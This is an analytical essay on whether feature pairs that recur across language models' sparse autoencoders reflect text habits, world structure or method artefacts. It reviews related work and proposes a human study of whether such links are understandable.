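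The overlap between New Guinea and file compression looks like incidental interference. If so, its recurrence across models is surprising, because each topic has a great many others that it almost never appears with. Suppose there are 10,000 such topics for New Guinea, and each model places it close to three of them at random. Two models would then have an average of 3 × 3/10,000, or about 0.001, of these neighbors in common. Incidental interference can explain why unrelated features overlap, but a further constraint, such as the crowding in the ring example, would be needed to explain why the same ones overlap in different models.

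Structural interference recurs more naturally, and some of it connects features whose descriptions have little in common. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) took 301 words that people had rated on 28 scales, such as soft–hard and kind–cruel. For each scale, they used ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", to compute a direction in the model's input embeddings, then measured where the words fell along it. These positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7.

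People's ratings on such scales are correlated. For example, people tend to call the same things soft and kind, although one word describes texture and the other character. The directions in the models had a similar structure, and three dimensions accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation across all 28 scales. The researchers then moved single words along one direction and asked the model about the other scales. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for instance, made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". These side effects were proportional to the cosine between the two directions. The main tests used three Gemma-3 models. Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

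Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that this overlap between directions is a meaningful characteristic of human language. When they removed the correlations between directions, the match with human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. So at least some of the overlap contains information about meaning and recurs across model families.

Their scales are far from a random sample of features, though. The researchers chose them from psychological surveys in which people's ratings are known to be correlated, and nearly all the scales express some judgement about a thing. The result could explain shared pairs with a similar emotional tone, perhaps including Beethoven and frustration, but New Guinea and file compression have no obvious emotional tone in common. One could test this explanation by subtracting the three main dimensions from both directions in each pair and checking how many pairs still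 have a cosine above 0.4.

### Text, world or method

A pair that recurs for a systematic reason still has three possible explanations. It might reflect habits of writing, such as the spelling shared by "card" and the surname Card, or it might reflect the world that people write about. It might also come from the methods researchers use to find and match features.

The second and most ambitious interpretation is that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, as Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, text and images are like two sets of shadows cast by the same things, and a good enough model of either would recover those things.

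Their argument concerns networks that learn which observations occur close together. Under certain assumptions, the similarity such a network assigns to observations a and b is, apart from a constant, their *pointwise mutual information*:

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

If "December" appears in 1 per cent of all passages but 8 per cent of those that mention Christmas, the pointwise mutual information of the two words is log 8, or about 2.1. It is zero for two things that occur independently. If every event in the world had exactly one description and one image, these probabilities would be the same in text and in pictures, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities.

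Research on colours gives this some support. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in images, and compared this with arrangements from language models. Both roughly resembled the arrangement people perceive. But the researchers acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only if descriptions leave nothing out, and descriptions usually do leave things out. For example, they note that a photograph can't show belief in freedom of speech. It can't easily show file compression either.

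Gong and colleagues cite this hypothesis and say their findings strengthen the evidence of consistency across models. Newer work has narrowed what that evidence supports. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that widely used similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wide layers produce positive scores by chance when there are too few examples. Deep models have more layers to compare, so the best match between layers scores higher. To correct for these effects, the researchers shuffled which image went with which caption, repeated the analysis many times, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

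Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with captions. Before the correction, scores comparing the overall pattern of distances increased with the language model's ability. For one common measure, the correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Scores for shared nearest neighbours hardly changed, and their correlation with ability was about 0.85. The same items tended to be near each other in both models of a pair, but the distances between them did not match. Gröger and colleagues call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*.

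The agreement on neighbours is real but small in absolute terms. Huh and colleagues reported a highest score of 0.16 between language and vision models, where 1 is perfect agreement. With ten neighbours per item, the two models shared 1.6 neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance for a single pair of layers.

This result may give only limited support to the shared pairs. A close pair is a local relation, but Gröger and colleagues compared neighbouring *inputs*, such as captions, and most neighbouring captions are probably about similar things. Their result also suggests that a fixed cosine threshold of 0.4 is a poor way to compare models, because it depends on distances. A better criterion would be whether file compression is among New Guinea's ten nearest features in both models. Because a pair can turn up in any of many layers and components, the chance baseline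 should search all of them too.

Others accept that models have similar structure but object to the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises the objection that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues use the term, is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest version, in which models converge on the statistics of their observations, and warns that some apparent agreement may be spurious correlation. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), alignment is unlikely to depend on the models alone, because a representation depends on both the model and the data it receives. If two models receive similar web text, some of the similarity between their representations will come from that text.

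The third interpretation is that the method produces the shared pairs. This can give the same results as the other two, because SAEs for different models may blend the same features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes this blending to how often the features occur together, which is probably similar in most large collections of English text.

### Telling the explanations apart

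The explanations make different predictions about what happens to a recurring pair when one thing changes at a time:

| If the overlap comes from | New seed, same text | Text in an unrelated language | Directions found without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Usually disappears | Usually disappears | Remains in that one model |
| Habits of English text | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Structure of the world | Remains | Remains | Remains |
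| The SAEs | Remains | May remain | Disappears |

The first test is easy to run because several versions of Pythia-70M with different seeds already exist. The last is also easy: one could average a model's activations over many texts about New Guinea, subtract the average over other texts, and do the same for file compression. The cosine between the two resulting vectors would compare the topics without using an SAE. It would need a baseline of cosines for other pairs of topics, because averages can share components unrelated to either topic.

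The language test helps distinguish overlaps caused by the wording of the training text from overlaps caused by the things it describes. Chinese writers usually write Papua New Guinea's name in characters, without the letters P, N and G, but still call the image format PNG. If the abbreviation causes the overlap, the overlap should be much weaker in a model trained only on Chinese. If it persisted, that would be better evidence of a cause outside the English language, although Chinese and English writers also share software, encyclopedias and translated texts.

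Researchers could test the effect of a suspected habit in the training text by editing the text and retraining a model as small as Pythia-70M. For example, they could replace "PNG" with another abbreviation wherever it means Papua New Guinea, train models with several seeds on the original and edited text, and compare the angle between the two features.

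## What it would mean for the pattern to be opaque to people

If New Guinea lies near file compression because both share the abbreviation PNG, anyone can understand the link, though hardly anyone would guess it. So when Gong and colleagues call the shared organization "opaque to semantic intuition", they could mean any of four things:

1. People do not think of the link unprompted.
2. People do not recognize the link when they see both features and the texts that activate them.
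3. People cannot learn the link, even from many examples with feedback.
4. No human concept fits the link.

The first claim is easy to satisfy. Few people would guess that "salary" is related to salt, but the connection makes sense once they learn that the Latin for salt is *sal*. The last claim is ambiguous. It could mean that no *existing* concept fits the pattern, in which case people might still form a new one, as physicists did with entropy. It could also mean that nobody could ever form a concept that fits, which would rule out learning the pattern too.

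The annotation study by Gong and colleagues comes closest to testing recognition, but both of its annotators were language models, and the researchers left human studies to later work. At least one of the two annotators found a relation in only 27.7 per cent of the shared pairs. People might find fewer relations, because nobody has read about as many topics as a language model has. They might also find more, for example by noticing rhymes and spellings that a model can miss because it reads text in tokens. The study therefore doesn't directly support any of the four claims about people.

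The annotators had to describe any relation they reported, so an annotator that detected a link but couldn't put it into words had no good way to answer yes. The paired test with GPT-5-mini also asked for a reason. Gong and colleagues suggest that people might recognize the same "weak signals" as the models without being able to justify their answers, but neither test could detect this kind of recognition, even in a language model.

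### Beethoven and frustration

One shared pair consists of a feature for the name "Beethoven" and a feature for expressions of frustration or annoyance. Both annotators judged the two unrelated. Gong and colleagues hypothesize that because Beethoven was deaf when he wrote his celebrated late works, texts that mention him may often mention frustration or suffering too. They offer this as an example of what the shared pairs might reveal.

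The story is plausible, but such stories are easy to find in composers' lives. Mozart had money troubles, and Schumann died in an asylum. If the Beethoven feature had been close to a feature for happiness, the "Ode to Joy" would have explained it just as well. The 1992 comedy *Beethoven*, about a St Bernard that exasperates its owner, explains the annoyance better than deafness does.

As with the annotators' links, a story that links two features is weak evidence that they are close if people can find one almost as often for pairs that are not close. If people can think of a link for 60 per cent of close pairs and 50 per cent of random ones, finding a link raises the probability that a pair is close from 50 per cent to only about 55 per cent.

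An explanation is more convincing if it correctly predicts something its inventors had not yet checked. If the deafness explanation is right, the frustration feature should be active more often in passages about Beethoven than in similar passages about Haydn, and most of the difference should disappear without the passages that mention deafness. Steering along the Beethoven direction might also make words about hearing more likely, whereas the film explanation predicts words about dogs.

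Gong and colleagues illustrate steering along the Beethoven direction on their conference slide with an unfinished sentence about a brother who has tried a new recipe. The sentence is useful because it has nothing to do with music. But even a clear rise in words for frustration would not favour the deafness explanation over the dog explanation, because any overlap between the Beethoven and frustration directions could produce that rise, whatever caused the overlap.

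### Links that people might recognize but would not guess

Words can also affect language models in ways people would not expect. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT. They trained only the new word's vector, until using the word to describe the kind of answer they wanted produced single-sentence replies. When they asked the model for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack".

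Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions reduced Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median reply of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues use the term *machine-only synonyms* for words that seem unrelated to each other to people but have similar effects in a model. In other examples, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it more flattering, and asking for a "tiny" answer made it wrong more often.

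This resembles the shared pairs because the unexpected link works in more than one model. But both models come from Google, so the link may not extend to other model families. The researchers also compared "lack" with no added request, so an arbitrary word in the same sentence might have shortened the replies too. Not every word does, since "record" did not change the number of sentences in Gemma's replies.

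Nobody asked people whether these words seemed related to their effects. People might well recognize both links once they saw them, since a short answer lacks detail and "unrivaled" is a word that flatterers use. "Machine-only" may therefore just mean that people would not have guessed the links beforehand.

Such claims have a longer history in image recognition, where they concern *adversarial examples*. These are images altered to make a network misclassify them, often by changes too small for people to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed these mistakes to patterns in the training images that are highly predictive but easy to disrupt. In their experiments, networks trained only on adversarial images still classified ordinary new images well, which would be surprising if the patterns were just noise.

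Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", inferring this from the brittleness rather than from asking people. Zhou and Firestone did ask people, in a 2019 study that Buckner describes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). They showed people images designed to fool networks, many of which looked like nonsense, and asked which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, people guessed correctly more often than chance. They could recognize something in these images that they probably wouldn't have described unprompted, but this doesn't show that they could see the much fainter alterations used in other adversarial examples.

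Later work divided the supposedly incomprehensible patterns into several kinds. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with patterns people understand, and may be more interpretable than they look. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some adversarial images exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than patterns in the data. The shared pairs could be a similar mixture. Some might have ordinary explanations that the annotators missed, while others might result from faults in the SAEs or the matching.

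### Teaching new concepts to chess grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from a network comes from chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts behind its plans. They compared the line of play it preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a direction **v** in activation space that separated them:

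$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t} \ \text{ for every move } t$$

Here **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations for positions in the preferred line and the worse line. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v** keeps that direction as simple as possible. The researchers kept only directions that they could teach to another AI system and that contained information missing from human games.

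Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before training and 47 per cent after. In one of the first puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster would have moved it to immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which later allows White to sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards. The researchers could describe the concept only roughly,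 and they say their explanations may not capture it fully.

The sample is small. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with this many gains and losses, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. They also acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the particular concepts.

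*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who apparently failed to learn a concept that involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before training but rejected its move in another afterwards. The researchers also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. A test that counts only final answers can therefore underestimate what people have learned.

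The study suggests that people can learn some concepts for which they have no name. It can't show how common such concepts are, because the researchers first discarded any they could not teach to another AI system. Learning is also easier to measure in chess, because some moves are better than others. Knowing why New Guinea lies near file compression has no obvious practical use, so a study of the shared pairs would need its own task with right and wrong answers.

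### What networks share with each other and with people

Gong and colleagues claim the pairs are both shared and opaque. In vision research, however, the responses people find hardest to understand are often specific to one network.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with random noise and altered it until a network's activations at one stage matched those for a natural image. The resulting image, called a *model metamer*, may look nothing like the original, but the network responds to both almost identically. People sorted these images into 16 categories. They did worse on metamers from later stages and were close to chance on those from the last stages, even though the networks still assigned these images to the original category. Experiments with speech gave similar results.

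The researchers also showed each network's metamers to other networks. How well the other networks recognized an image was a good predictor of how well people did, and both tended to fail on the same images. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. The experiments test what a network ignores, so they are only indirect evidence about overlapping features.

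Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, summarized how each of 162 vision models arranged 22,248 photographs, using 50 dimensions per model. Each dimension grouped certain images, such as pictures of animals or pictures with a similar texture. The researchers then measured how consistently each dimension recurred in other models, and asked online participants to label 1,059 of the dimensions as "semantic", "visual", "both" or "neither".

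Participants labelled 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions "neither", compared with 4 per cent of the most shared ones. This is the most direct human evidence that what networks share tends to be intelligible. But 50 dimensions are a very coarse summary, which may favour broad categories that are easy to name. The SAEs for Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small have far more features, and many of them are about single words or fragments.

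The result also doesn't contradict the claim about shared pairs. New Guinea and file compression are both intelligible topics, and only their closeness is puzzling. Mahner and colleagues asked people what each dimension represented, but testing the shared pairs would require asking why two dimensions were close.

Chen and Bonner (2025) found in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that the dimensions shared by many vision networks were also the ones most similar to human brain activity, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly lowered its similarity to the brain. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* extends the argument to language and concludes that high-performing networks and brains converge on the same representations.

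If this is also true of close pairs, the shared pairs might reflect associations that people have too. People can't report everything their brains represent. Most English speakers say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball" without being able to state the rule. Gong and colleagues suggest that people might likewise choose the right partner for a feature more often than chance without knowing why.

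### Artefacts and missing words

A pattern can be real and useful for prediction without being a fact about the things it seems to describe. Buckner calls such patterns *artefacts*. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest on a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably triggered a visual migraine. This happened nowhere else in Germany, so the migraine perfectly predicted the forest, but nobody would call the migraine a property of the forest.

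A pattern that people don't understand isn't necessarily an artefact. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people. Buckner therefore proposes testing whether a pattern appears with several different methods and whether changing it changes anything else. A visual disturbance caused by a migraine would fail the second test, because medication would remove it without changing the forest the person is looking at.

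The overlap between New Guinea and file compression would be an artefact in this sense if it depended only on the positions of other features, as the angles between distant classes on the ring do. The overlap would then not reflect anything the two topics have in common, just as a lens flare doesn't depict an object. People could still understand the overlap, as they can understand flares if they know some optics, but they would learn how networks store features rather than anything about New Guinea.

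Whether it matters that a pair might be an artefact depends on the purpose, as Buckner also argues. Someone who wants to manipulate a model can exploit an artefact as easily as a meaningful association. But Gong and colleagues also hope that the pairs will generate hypotheses about latent knowledge, and an artefact would be of little use for that.

A link might also seem incomprehensible only because there is no word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that researchers should invent words for the machines' concepts. They grant that existing words may be able to describe any concept at length, but argue that long descriptions are impractical, just as it would be hard to talk about houses without the word "house". They describe the AlphaZero concepts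 as "alien, but learnable".

If they are right, the lack of a word for something is weak evidence that people can't understand it. Gong and colleagues write on their slide that many of the structures "cannot be readily verbalized". That may be true even if people could learn the structures from examples, as the grandmasters seem to have done.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think new words can reduce confirmation bias. When OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it a "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have reminded people that what the neuron tracked might differ from human sentiment. For the same reason, calling the Beethoven pair "the deafness link" before testing it would be unwise.

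But a new word doesn't explain anything by itself. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue" for things that are green before a certain time or blue after it, and anyone can learn the word from that definition. One could just as easily invent a word for "New Guinea or file compression" and still not know why the two features are close.

### A blind test with people

A human study could test the first three claims separately. It would use shared pairs that had already reappeared in several SAEs, so that participants would not be judging accidental pairs. For each real pair, A and B, the researchers would choose a decoy C from the same layer, with a direction nearly perpendicular to A's and a gloss as dissimilar from A's as B's is. C would also be a partner in another real pair, so that each feature would appear equally often as a real partner and as a decoy.

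This would improve on the paired test with GPT-5-mini, which compared two pairs of four different features. A pair could win just because its features had clearer texts. If A is the same in both pairs and every feature takes both roles, clear texts give real pairs no advantage.

Participants would see about 20 texts for each feature, including some that activate it weakly, but no glosses. Neither they nor the people running the sessions would know which partners were real. Separate groups of participants would do the following tasks:

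1. **Guess.** Participants see only the texts for A and list the topics that come to mind. Other people then judge whether the list fits B or C better.
2. **Choose.** Participants see A, B and C, and choose the partner that belongs with A. They do not have to give a reason.
3. **Learn.** Participants make the same choice for 100 pairs, with feedback after each one. They then take a test on new pairs made up of features they have not seen before. A control group receives random feedback, to separate learning from mere practice.
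4. **Explain.** Participants write an explanation for a pair without knowing whether it is real. New participants then use the explanation to predict which of two unfamiliar features lies closer to A.

The last task distinguishes discoveries from stories made up afterwards, because explanations for real pairs should improve the predictions more than explanations for decoys do. Hewitt and colleagues similarly tested Gemma's descriptions of its new words. They replaced the word in the prompt with a description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. On average, detailed descriptions produced 83 per cent of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 92 per cent for the new words themselves and 25 per cent for the model's first synonym.

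The number of judgements needed depends on how easily people can see the links. If people choose the real partner 64 per cent of the time, as GPT-5-mini did in its easier comparison, about 100 independent choices would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent level. At 55 per cent, about 780 choices would be needed. Several people's answers about the same pair are not independent, so adding pairs would be better than asking more people about the same few.

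If people scored 50 per cent on the choosing task but 60 per cent after feedback, the links would be hard to recognize but possible to learn. If scores stayed at 50 per cent, the links would be opaque to those participants after that amount of training, though experts or people trained for longer might do better. No experiment of this kind could show that a link fits no human concept, because someone might later think of one that fits.

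The study should also include pairs with a known but hidden link, such as the two "card" features, to check that participants read the texts carefully.
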